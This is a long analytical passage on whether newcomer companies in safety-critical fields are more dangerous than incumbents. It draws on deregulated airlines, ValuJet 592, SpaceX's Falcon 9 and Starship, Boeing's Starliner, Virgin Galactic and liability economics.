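Early release might also provoke a backlash. Barkenbus (2018) warned that imposing a technical solution on a sceptical public could set the technology back, and Kalra herself said that one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry. In the model, crashes slow adoption only if the user assumes they will, because the user sets the pace of adoption. Even if a backlash would cancel the early scenario's entire saving of 1.1 million lives, and waiting carried no such risk, early release would save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about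 47 per cent. A milder backlash would have to be more likely than that to reverse the result. The danger is still real, and the Progressive Policy Institute cites a survey in which only 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car.

In their report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves wrote that the lowest threshold "may be too permissive" given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives.

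A total of lives saved also leaves out who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a technology that reduces deaths in vehicles but increases deaths among cyclists. Suppose deaths among car occupants fell from 80 to 60 while deaths among cyclists rose from 20 to 30. The total would fall by 10, but cyclists would face more risk while car occupants got the benefit. Someone who cares only about the total would accept this, but someone who thinks people should not bear risks for others' benefit without consenting might not.

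### Predictions and conditions

If this view is right, newcomers should fail more often than incumbents during development but less often once their products are in service. Supporters often cite SpaceX's flight record as an example. The prediction fails if a newcomer's accident rate stays high once customers depend on the product. A fair test has to define in advance when development ends, since a company could otherwise classify every accident as part of testing. It also has to count the newcomers that went bankrupt during development.

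The best defenders of learning by failure accept limits on it, which together amount to four conditions.

Testing can replace established norms only where the damage from failure is limited and recoverable, as when a company loses an empty prototype and can build another. Thierer concedes this by making an exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm, as did Musk when he hoped that Falcon Heavy would at least not destroy the launch pad.

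Failures must also be visible, or nobody will know there is anything to correct. Musk's 10 per cent test relies on this, so it works badly for slow damage inside a structure, which may give no sign until the structure breaks.

Engineers must understand a failure before the product exposes many more people to the same fault. The writer Virginia Postrel, whom Thierer quotes, calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation", but engineers can correct a mistake only if they find its cause.

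Lastly, the people harmed by a failure must have chosen the risk. Thierer defends people's freedom to make choices that others consider unwise, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car made no such choice. Passengers have chosen the risk only if they know roughly what the company knows about it. This condition applies to Stockton Rush, who took paying passengers aboard his Titan submersible and defended it as an innovation that outside rules would hold back.

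A company can meet these conditions at one stage of a project and not at the next. A company testing an uncrewed rocket may meet all four if the rocket explodes over an empty sea and sends back good data. With people aboard, the same explosion could kill them, so the company would no longer meet all four, however much its engineers learned.

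## The view that outside control decides the outcome

A third view, which draws on economics and law, is that a newcomer's attitude matters less than whether outsiders can block or penalise what it does. A regulator can withhold a licence, a customer can refuse to buy, an insurer can refuse cover, and a court can make the company pay for the harm it causes. The two earlier views instead attribute safety to the company itself, either to the old lessons it respects or to the tests it runs.

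If outside control decides the outcome, a brash company with a demanding customer may be safer than a modest one that nobody checks. SpaceX could not fly NASA's astronauts until NASA agreed, and many financial technology companies can offer bank accounts only through a partner bank. Disasters at companies under strong outside control would count against this view, as would good records at companies that nobody could have stopped. As with safety norms, a fair test has to judge the outsider's powers, staff and independence on evidence from before the accident.

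### Growing too big to ban

Some companies set out to weaken outside control. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses for which changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan". Most large companies lobby, but these cannot operate as planned unless the law changes or goes unenforced. They start where the law is unclear, or break it, and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. If regulators act, the companies ask their users to pressure politicians. The strategy suits well-funded companies, which can afford low prices while they build a following.

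Ride-hailing is the best-known example. Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in 2014, before the city had legalised their service. It did so later that year, and in 2015 the council voted to require fingerprint checks of drivers. The companies spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace that rule, lost in May 2016, and left the city. Both returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rule with a statewide law.

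*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that such tactics have some value as a source of "democratic feedback", because people can try a service before their representatives decide whether to allow it. This argument is stronger for fares and waiting times, which a passenger can judge on the first ride, than for rare hazards or risks to pedestrians.

Regulatory entrepreneurship also makes the third view harder to separate from the other two. A company that dislikes rules may spend money to remove whoever could enforce them, so its attitude partly determines how much outside control it faces.

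### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Courts act after the harm, but the prospect of paying damages should make a company careful beforehand, provided that it could pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models the behaviour of "judgment proof" parties, whose assets are too small to fully pay for the harm they might cause.

Suppose a company can spend $3 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $1 million, so society gains $9 million from the $3 million spent. But a company with $100 million in assets cannot lose more than $100 million, so its own expected loss falls only from $1 million to $100,000. It would spend $3 million to save $900,000, so it declines.

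In general, a company that cares only about its own money will take a precaution if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*A*, *H*)

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without it and with it, *A* is the company's assets and *H* is the harm. In the example, the precaution starts to pay once the company has about $333 million, which is $3 million divided by 0.009.

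More money can therefore make a company more careful, which is the opposite of what people often fear from well-funded newcomers. A start-up that refused the precaution when it had $100 million would accept it after raising another $400 million.

Limited liability weakens this conclusion. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however rich they are, and a rich company may leave dangerous work to a subsidiary or contractor with few assets. But a nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can cost the company more than it saved. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez oil spill increased their liability.

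Courts may also fail to make the company pay. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company in the example would need about $667 million in assets before the precaution saved it money. A harm of $1 trillion would exceed the assets of almost any company. Courts also have no accepted price for some losses, such as the extinction of a species.

Competition with a rival can outweigh the effect of a company's wealth. Suppose the precaution takes three months, during which the company would lose $20 million in profit to a rival. The precaution would then cost the company $23 million, so even a company that could pay for the whole accident would decline to take it. Society would still want the precaution, because the rival's gain roughly offsets the company's loss.

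*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies. The law could require companies to hold enough assets to cover the harm, but this would keep out some small companies whose business is worth its risks. It could instead require insurance. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the company takes the precaution, the company will spend $3 million on it to save $9 million in premiums. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the company loses even the $0.9 million saving that gave it some reason to be careful when uninsured.

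Airline insurers have not been strict. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, noted that premiums usually followed the record of the whole industry rather than that of each airline. Rose (1991), in the review *Fear of Flying?*, cites an estimate that after a crash that was the airline's own fault, the increases in its liability premiums over the next five years added up to about 90 per cent of one year's premium.

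Passengers were not much stricter with airlines. In the early years of deregulation, an airline lost about 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic after a fatal crash, though that estimate was statistically weak. Investors may have paid more attention to the regulator. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer's shares fell by about 10 per cent, and they fell by another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded every DC-10.

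### The airlines that entered after 1978

Until 1978 a federal board controlled American air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then ended those controls but kept the FAA's safety rules. According to Moses and Savage, the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. These newcomers provide the best large test of whether being new is itself dangerous, because researchers could include the airlines that never crashed. They all needed the FAA's approval to fly, so they do not show what happens when a newcomer rejects the rules.

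Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, estimated a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. They weighted each fatal accident by the share of passengers it killed, so a crash that killed half of them counted as half a crash, and divided the total by the number of flights. Higgins (1987), in an MIT thesis also called *Airline Safety*, had explained the reasons for this method. Airlines do not reliably report minor accidents, and a rate per mile would be unfair to airlines with short routes because most fatal accidents happen during take-off or landing. From 1979 to 1986, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, about 14 times as high.

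That gap is based on three fatal crashes, one at each of three new airlines. The other sixteen had no passenger deaths. If crashes happen at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average, given a count of three, is about 0.6 to 8.8. The newcomers' true risk could therefore have been anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to almost three times the estimate. Even a fifth would be nearly three times the established airlines' risk, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain.

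Barnett and Higgins also concluded that deregulation had slowed the improvement in air safety. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, objected that they had assumed deregulation could not have made the established airlines safer. This is a fair criticism of their conclusion about deregulation, but it doesn't affect their comparison of new and established airlines.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, also writing in 1989, reached a different answer. They compared the rates of all accidents, fatal or not, from 1982 to 1985, in a sample that included 25 new airlines. The newcomers had a higher average rate, but their individual rates varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The two researchers also found that new airlines did about as well as established ones in FAA inspections, and found weak evidence that they spent relatively more on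 maintenance. In a third study from that year, covering 105 airlines, Evans found that the newcomers' accident rate was less than half that of established airlines in otherwise similar conditions. Evans suggested that regulators might have watched the new airlines more closely.

The studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. In official American statistics, an "accident" may be a crash that kills everyone aboard or a fall that breaks one passenger's leg. Researchers get more data by counting all accidents, though most of it concerns less serious events. If they count deaths instead, they measure what passengers fear most, but the result depends on a handful of crashes.

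Researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Most studies counted Pacific Southwest Airlines and World Airways as new, although Pacific Southwest had flown within California since 1948 and World had flown charters before deregulation. World had two accidents between 1981 and 1985 on so few flights that its rate was 51 per million departures.

Both findings may be right. Rose reports that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, although experience had little effect on accidents overall. Pilot error started 0.60 accidents per million departures at new airlines, compared with 0.16 at the largest established airlines. Newcomers may have had an ordinary number of accidents but more fatal ones, though there were too few crashes to be sure.

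Airlines' finances seem to have affected their safety too. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline's operating margin, its operating profit as a share of revenue, predicted its accident rate the following year. After adjusting for factors such as flight length and experience, Rose found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with an accident rate about 7 per cent lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, with no clear effect at the largest. The link was stronger still when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it can't be explained only by good managers both making profits and preventing accidents.

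This fits Shavell's reasoning, because an airline close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. But Rose could not separate that explanation from others, such as a shortage of cash for maintenance. Profit also differs from funding, since a newcomer may have plenty of investors' money and no profit. Working capital, the study's nearest measure of available cash, gave inconsistent results. Medium-sized airlines with more of it reported fewer hazardous incidents, but small and large airlines with more of it reported more.

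Evidence from the same period counts against the view that outside control decides everything. Moses and Savage cite a calculation that the FAA had four inspectors per airline in 1978 and 1.5 in 1985. The agency admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections while it was certifying new airlines. Yet the accident rate for large jet airlines was 36 per cent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Better aircraft may have hidden the harm from weaker inspection, but nobody has shown this.

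Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, offer better evidence for outside control. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training and maintenance. According to Rose, their passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because they had fewer accidents from causes the new rules addressed.

### ValuJet 592

ValuJet, a low-fare airline, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. On 11 May 1996 one of its DC-9s caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard.

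The fire began in a shipment of oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they operate. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft. AVweb's *Close-Up* recounts that SabreTech's mechanics did not fit the required safety caps and that a clerk labelled the canisters "empty". ValuJet then loaded them as cargo, although it had no authority to carry hazardous materials. The crew could not reach the cargo hold in flight. The hold's only protection was a limited air supply meant to smother any fire, which could not work because the canisters produced oxygen.

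The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed SabreTech, ValuJet and the FAA in *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). SabreTech had no formal system for tracking hazardous materials. The board also found that ValuJet "did not adequately oversee" its contractor, as quoted in Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*. Ramon Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that the FAA had failed to act on the board's 1988 recommendation to put smoke detectors and fire-fighting equipment in cargo holds of that type.

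According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, regulators had approved the hold's design in 1966, and established airlines flew aircraft with the same kind of hold. ValuJet's own failing was that it did not properly supervise the contractor it relied on.

The FAA knew before the crash that ValuJet had problems. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, lists what inspectors had found. In October 1994 they recorded 35 violations. ValuJet had flown one aircraft with broken cargo door locks and another more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line. It paid an $8,500 fine for these two violations. In September 1995 inspectors found 58 violations. A special review produced another 130 findings in a report dated 6 May 1996, five days before the crash. The FAA had ample evidence and the legal power to ground the airline, but ValuJet kept flying until June, when it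 stopped under an agreement with the agency.

The FAA also had no good method for deciding which airlines to watch. It inspected new large airlines about three times as often, per departure, as established ones. But up to the end of 1994 it inspected ValuJet only about a third as often as other new large airlines, even though ValuJet's incident rate was 40 per cent above their average.

GAO also compared airlines in their first five years with older ones in 1990–94. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures and the established ones 0.36. Almost all of the difference came from airlines with larger aircraft, where the rates were 1.35 and 0.30, and only three of the 29 new airlines in that group had any accidents. Incidents, which are less serious and more common, show a clearer pattern. At new large airlines, the incident rate more than tripled between the first and second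 years of operation. FAA officials suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft, an explanation that fits ValuJet well. If they were right, a regulator should worry more about how fast an airline is growing than about its age.

ValuJet resumed flying in September 1996 under an agreement that initially limited it to 15 aircraft. An FAA review that month recommended closer surveillance of new airlines for at least their first five years. In 1998 the agency finally required airlines to fit smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like the one on Flight 592. GAO (2005) found that the FAA had begun using data and teams of inspectors to choose extra checks for airlines other than the long-established "legacy" carriers, but had not fully implemented this approach.

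## Can test flights replace proof before flight? SpaceX, Boeing and Virgin Galactic

The new airlines of the 1980s flew ordinary aircraft under the usual FAA rules. SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, built its own rockets and had its own method for showing that they worked.

For decades, most rocket models flew only a few times a year, and each rocket was used once. One failed launch could destroy a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so engineers tried to find every fault beforehand. They calculated the load on each part, tested samples well beyond it, kept records of where materials came from, and argued over the results in long reviews. NASA relied on this method so heavily that it put two astronauts aboard the space shuttle's first launch, in 1981.

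SpaceX does much more of its learning in flight. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008. The company builds prototypes quickly, expects to lose some, and changes the next one. The US Air Force took a similar approach in the 1950s, when it lost many of its early Atlas missiles. Recovering most of the boosters is new, and it lets SpaceX's engineers inspect used hardware that other companies leave on the seabed. By the end of November 2026, SpaceX had landed boosters 680 times in 693 attempts.

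SpaceX had therefore chosen not to use an established method, but it still needed evidence to show customers. In December 2008, when the company was close to running out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

### Two lost rockets

On 28 June 2015 the nineteenth Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, broke up a little over two minutes after launch while carrying cargo to the space station. A strut in the upper stage had snapped and released a tank of high-pressure helium. SpaceX calculated that the strut had failed at about a fifth of its certified load, and blamed a defective part. NASA's review team put more of the blame on SpaceX. The company had used an industrial-grade steel part instead of an aerospace-grade one in a critical place and at very low temperatures. It had not tested the part adequately, and it had disregarded the manufacturer's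 advice to load it to no more than a quarter of its strength.

This loss fits the view that newcomers relearn old lessons. Aerospace companies control their materials to catch weak parts like this strut, and eighteen earlier launches had not exposed the weakness. SpaceX replaced the struts and said it would test each new one individually. It also changed the software of its Dragon cargo capsule, which had survived the break-up and might have landed safely if it had been programmed to open its parachutes.

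The second loss is harder to blame on a forgotten lesson. On 1 September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad in Florida while SpaceX was fuelling it for an engine test. Staff had cleared the pad, so nobody was injured, but the explosion destroyed the Israeli communications satellite on top of the rocket. SpaceX had recently begun chilling its liquid oxygen further to make it denser, so that the rocket could carry more. Investigators concluded that oxygen had collected in buckles between the metal liner of a helium tank and its carbon-fibre wrapping, then ignited. Few rockets had combined such tanks with such cold oxygen, so SpaceX had little industry experience to draw on. It first changed the way it loaded the helium and later redesigned the tank.

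### Fuelling with astronauts aboard

The explosion intensified an existing dispute. Chilled oxygen soon warms up, so SpaceX loads it in about the last 35 minutes before launch, and it proposed to do this with astronauts already in their seats. NASA had always fuelled the rocket before astronauts boarded. In December 2015, nine months before the explosion, a NASA advisory committee chaired by the former astronaut Thomas Stafford objected unanimously that the plan went against safety criteria more than 50 years old.

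There was a serious argument for SpaceX's plan to fuel the rocket after the astronauts board. Under the older practice of fuelling first, the astronauts and the staff who help them aboard spend time next to a fully fuelled rocket. SpaceX's staff leave before fuelling starts, so fewer people are near the rocket when it is dangerous. The astronauts have to sit through the fuelling, but the capsule's escape engines are ready to carry them clear.

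NASA accepted the procedure in August 2018, on condition that SpaceX first demonstrate it five times on the final version of the rocket. SpaceX won this exemption from an old practice by persuading an outside body that could have refused. No crew has yet had to escape during fuelling, so experience doesn't show which order is safer.

### What NASA required before carrying a crew

NASA wanted two different spacecraft to take astronauts to the station, so that it would have a backup if one had problems. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing for Starliner and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Each company could propose its own engineering standards if NASA agreed they were as good as its own.

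NASA also set a target of no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission. The shuttle lost its crew on about 1 in 68 flights.

Test flights could not have shown that Crew Dragon met this target, because by the 3/*p* rule that would have taken about 810 flights without a fatal accident. NASA had to rely on analysis, which combined estimates of how often parts fail with models of other dangers, such as debris striking the capsule in orbit. Before the first crewed flight, in May 2020, the analysis put the risk of a fatal accident at 1 in 276. Such an estimate is only as reliable as the list of hazards it is based on, as NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle had shown.

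Tests checked the analysis where mistakes would matter most. NASA asked for seven flights of Falcon 9 in the design that would carry astronauts, so SpaceX could not rely on the record of earlier versions. In March 2019, SpaceX flew a capsule to the space station without a crew. Six weeks after its return, the same capsule exploded on a test stand because a leaking valve had let propellant into the wrong part of the escape system. SpaceX replaced that type of valve, and in January 2020 it tested the escape system during a Falcon 9 flight. Boeing instead used analysis, backed by a test from the ground, to show that its escape system would work in flight.

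NASA certified Crew Dragon and Falcon 9 to carry people in 2020, and they had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by the agency's inspector general. SpaceX therefore succeeded with astronauts within the old safety regime. It added tests to the analysis, and NASA examined both.

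### Falcon 9 and Atlas V

The natural comparison for Falcon 9 is Atlas V, a rocket from United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin jointly own. Atlas V was developed under the older approach and has flown much less often.

| | Launches | Failures in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, 2010 to November 2026 | 721 | 2, plus 1 partial failure |
| Falcon 9 Block 5, the current version, since May 2018 | 651 | 1 |
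| Atlas V, October 2007 to July 2026 | 100 | 0 |

SpaceX's own figure, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, is a success rate above 99 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reports.

At 95 per cent confidence, Atlas V's 100 launches without a failure rule out a failure rate worse than about 1 in 33. Falcon 9's one failure in 651 launches rules out a rate worse than about 1 in 137. Falcon 9's record is more informative because it covers more launches, but the two records don't show which rocket is more reliable.

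Both records would look worse if they started earlier. Atlas V's run begins just after a launch in June 2007 that left its satellites in too low an orbit, and Block 5 came after the losses of 2015 and 2016. If we count every version of the Falcon and include the explosion on the pad, SpaceX lost its main payload three times in 722 attempts, or about once in 240. Two of those losses came in the first 29 attempts, so early customers bore much of the loss that SpaceX learned from.

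"Success" also means only that the payload reached its orbit. A Falcon 9 launch in February 2025 counts as a success, although the upper stage failed to make its final burn after delivering its satellites and came down out of control over Poland, where police collected several of its tanks.

### Starliner

Boeing had worked with NASA for decades, and its spacecraft was supposed to be the safe choice. NASA OIG found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of this experience and because Boeing used parts that had flown before. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules and never used its contractual right to see Boeing's flight-simulator training data. Steve Stich, NASA's manager for the programme, had suggested in 2020 that the agency naturally spent more time on SpaceX because its approach was newer. SpaceX may therefore have benefited from being a newcomer that NASA did not yet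 trust.

Starliner's problems were evident from its first flight, an uncrewed test in December 2019. A clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters excessively and miss its planned orbit, and ten thrusters failed. Boeing had tested the software only in segments. A test of the whole mission, from launch to docking, would have exposed the error. Before the second attempt, in August 2021, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut. The capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three more thrusters failed on the way, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

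NASA then put two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, aboard the third flight, in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as they approached the station, and for a time Starliner could not move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA eventually sent the capsule home empty, and another thruster failed on the way down, leaving a single backup for one direction of control. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators concluded that losing that backup too would have killed any crew aboard. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected a flight of eight to 14 days, came home in a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

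The thrusters had overheated. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the heat vaporised some of the oxidiser before it reached the combustion chamber, and made poorly secured valve seals swell and block the flow. Chamber pressure then left its permitted range, and the software stopped using the thrusters.

Ground tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. But the investigations "often stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", in the words of NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, and sometimes accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". Boeing and NASA therefore did not meet one of the main conditions for learning from failure in test flights, which is to understand a fault before exposing more people to it.

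In February 2026 NASA published the findings of an independent investigation team and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that costs more than $2 million or in which a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the $2 million threshold. NASA said the classification reflected the potential for a much worse outcome. The agency took 21 months to decide on the classification, partly because of worries about the programme's reputation.

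The team traced the incident to three organisational causes. NASA's hands-off contract left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft, Boeing's engineering let the thrusters operate outside their qualified limits, and NASA's programme office wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) adds that Boeing had relied on subcontractors without enough oversight, much as ValuJet did.

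In the team's 66 interviews, people described yelling in meetings held while the astronauts were in orbit, and one said that arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought that NASA was having to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had complained of the same reversal on the night before Challenger's launch. Over five years, launch dates had slipped so often that the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch.

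Isaacman was in an awkward position to judge, because he had flown twice on Crew Dragon as a private astronaut. But the team finished in November 2025, a month before he took office, and he blamed NASA at least as much as Boeing. Boeing did not dispute the findings and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical faults and "driven significant cultural changes".

The inspector general's audit recommended holding back payments to Boeing until NASA certifies the capsule. Howell (2026) describes the audit in more detail in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*. Boeing plans to fly Starliner in January 2027 with only cargo on board. Wall (2026) reported in September, in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*, that the capsule's next crew will have to wait until 2028.

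NASA's wish for a second supplier became an argument for flying a capsule that was not ready, which helped put Wilmore and Williams in danger. The case for redundancy still holds, because they got home on another spacecraft that the agency was able to send.

### Starship and the aircraft below

SpaceX is still testing Starship, its largest rocket, and flies it without a crew. This protects the company's own people from a failure in flight, but it does less to protect people under the flight path.

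Starship takes off from the Texas coast and crosses busy Caribbean airspace. When the FAA approved the flights in 2022, it predicted "minor or minimal" effects on air traffic. In three of the five launches in 2025, Starship exploded at an unexpected point, and two of those explosions dropped burning debris across airline routes, according to a ProPublica investigation.

At least 11 aircraft were in the area that the FAA closed after the first explosion, on 16 January, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave. Others circled outside until they ran low on fuel, and an airliner from Madrid with 283 people aboard crossed the closed area to reach Puerto Rico. Debris damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands. After checking that critical safety systems, such as the rocket's ability to destroy itself, had worked, the FAA let SpaceX fly again in March while the investigation was still open, and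 that Starship also exploded.

Nothing hit an aircraft, and the FAA called a catastrophe "extremely improbable" because the agency limits how many aircraft are exposed. That may be true, but outsiders can't check. SpaceX gave the government its estimates of where the debris fell, and neither has published them. Aaron Boley, who studies the hazard at the University of British Columbia, says a 300-gram fragment could destroy an airliner. The largest pilots' union asked the FAA to suspend the flights until SpaceX had found and corrected the cause. The FAA never suspended the licence, and in May it raised the annual launch limit from five to 25. The law requires the FAA to promote the space industry as well as regulate it, which the union's safety chair called "a direct conflict of interest".

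SpaceX replied publicly that it learns from its mistakes and that doing so makes Starship more reliable. Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, also said the company wanted to help the FAA track rockets and their debris in real time. Musk said "Rockets are hard" after the March explosion.

The FAA was more careful with the next flight, in May. It closed a 1,600-nautical-mile corridor in advance and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. This reduced the danger but put more of the burden on airlines, since the closure could affect 175 or more flights.

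Starship then met every major objective of its August flight. In a post quoted in The Space Review's *Back in the win column* (2025), Diez credited the lessons of "the last 4 vehicle failures", one of which happened on the ground. The method had worked for the engineers, though it caused long delays. In 2026 SpaceX put Starship's development and possible delays at the top of its list of risks for investors, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

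### Injuries on the ground

SpaceX's workers have also been hurt. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 injuries at the company since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations. At Starbase, the Starship site near Brownsville, the rate in 2022 was 4.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, compared with a space-industry average of 0.8. The rocket-testing site at McGregor, Texas, had a rate of 2.7 and the factory in Hawthorne, California, 1.8. The site in Redmond, Washington, matched the average.

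TechCrunch reported in July 2025, from federal injury records, that Starbase's injury rate for 2024 was 4.27, still well above the rates of rivals such as Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance. The comparison is a little unfair to Starbase, which combines manufacturing, testing and launching on one site. But a sixfold difference at a site with more than 1,600 workers is too large to be chance.

Many of the injuries had nothing to do with new technology. In 2014 Lonnie LeBlanc, a worker at McGregor, died of head injuries after the wind blew him off a trailer. He was sitting on a load of foam insulation to hold it down because there were no straps, and buying some would not have slowed rocket development.

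An accident in January 2022 was more closely related to how SpaceX works. During a pressure test in Hawthorne, a cover flew off a new Raptor engine and fractured the skull of a technician, Francisco Cabada, who was still in a coma nearly two years later. Former employees told Reuters that managers, under pressure from Musk to speed up, had told engineers to stop or limit testing individual parts before assembly. The remaining tests had found a flaw in the cover, but the redesigned part was not ready. Managers had also rejected a training programme because it would cause delays.

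SpaceX told California's safety regulator that it had amply tested the part and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure. It also used Musk's rule about named owners in its defense, arguing that a "responsible engineer" was accountable for the part's safety. But two employees said these engineers had little control over the team that ran the tests. A former official of the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, called SpaceX's argument "ludicrous", and the agency said employers are responsible for a safe workplace.

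Two former SpaceX employees disagreed with the critics. An engineer thought the company balanced speed and safety well, and an executive said Musk took safety objections seriously when they came from people willing to stand up to him.

Outside oversight of worker safety was weak. Several SpaceX sites failed for years to file the injury figures that OSHA requires, and Reuters found no penalty for it. Fines after accidents usually ran from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. NASA could have enforced a contract clause requiring a "robust and effective safety program and culture", but it did not comment on the company's record. SpaceX was careful with NASA's astronauts and much less careful with its own workers, a contrast that is easier to explain by who was checking than by a single safety culture.

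### SpaceShipTwo

Virgin Galactic, founded by Richard Branson in 2004, wanted to fly tourists to the edge of space. Its rocket plane, SpaceShipTwo, had a tail that pilots could fold upwards into a position called the feather to slow the descent. The aircraft maker Scaled Composites built and tested the plane.

On 31 October 2014, during the fourth rocket-powered flight, co-pilot Michael Alsbury unlocked the feather, the vehicle's folding tail, too early. He was supposed to wait until the vehicle reached 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it at about 0.8. The motors that move the tail could not hold it against the air at that speed, so it folded by itself and the vehicle broke apart. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, parachuted down with serious injuries.

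The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Scaled Composites had failed to consider and guard against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. The company's hazard analysis assumed that pilots would operate the feather correctly every time. They had to unlock it from memory during a short, violent part of the climb, and to abandon the flight if they unlocked it too late. Alsbury had not recently experienced such vibration and acceleration.

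The three earlier powered flights could not have revealed the danger, because nobody made the mistake on them. Engineers could have found it without a flight, by going through the pilots' tasks and asking what would happen if the pilots did each one too early, too late or not at all. A mechanical catch could then have prevented the error, and Virgin Galactic fitted one to its next vehicle, which carried paying passengers from 2023.

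The FAA's rules for experimental permits required an analysis of human error, and in 2013 the agency decided that the one from Scaled Composites fell short. It then waived the requirement, although the company had not asked for a waiver. The agency relied on other precautions but did not make sure that the company was following them. The board also criticised pressure within the FAA to decide on applications within 120 days, and the lack of a clear distinction between protecting the public and protecting the people on board.

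### The "learning period"

That line exists because Congress has, since 2004, barred the FAA from regulating the design or operation of commercial spacecraft to protect the people aboard, unless a feature or practice has already caused a death or serious injury, or come close to causing one. The FAA can still regulate to protect everyone else. Supporters call this the "learning period" and argue that rules written before anyone has enough experience to write good ones would lock in the wrong designs.

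The original ban was to last eight years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, and it now runs until 1 January 2028. In the meantime, companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers then sign a form accepting this.

This writes permissionless innovation into law, with passengers' consent as the main safeguard. But nobody could have warned a passenger on SpaceShipTwo that the feather might be unlocked early, because the company had not analysed that possibility. The ban also does not apply to NASA as a customer. NASA's requirements protected astronauts on their way to the station, and private passengers on Crew Dragon have benefited from them too, though no law guarantees this.

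### Testing as a substitute for analysis

Falcon 9 is the best evidence for the newcomers' view. The rocket lost two of its first 29 main payloads, but SpaceX flew it often, recovered the hardware and corrected faults, and it now has a longer reliable record than any rival. SpaceX could do this partly because most of its launches since 2020 have carried its own Starlink internet satellites. It could take risks with these because they were cheap and belonged to it, and later customers got a better-tested rocket.

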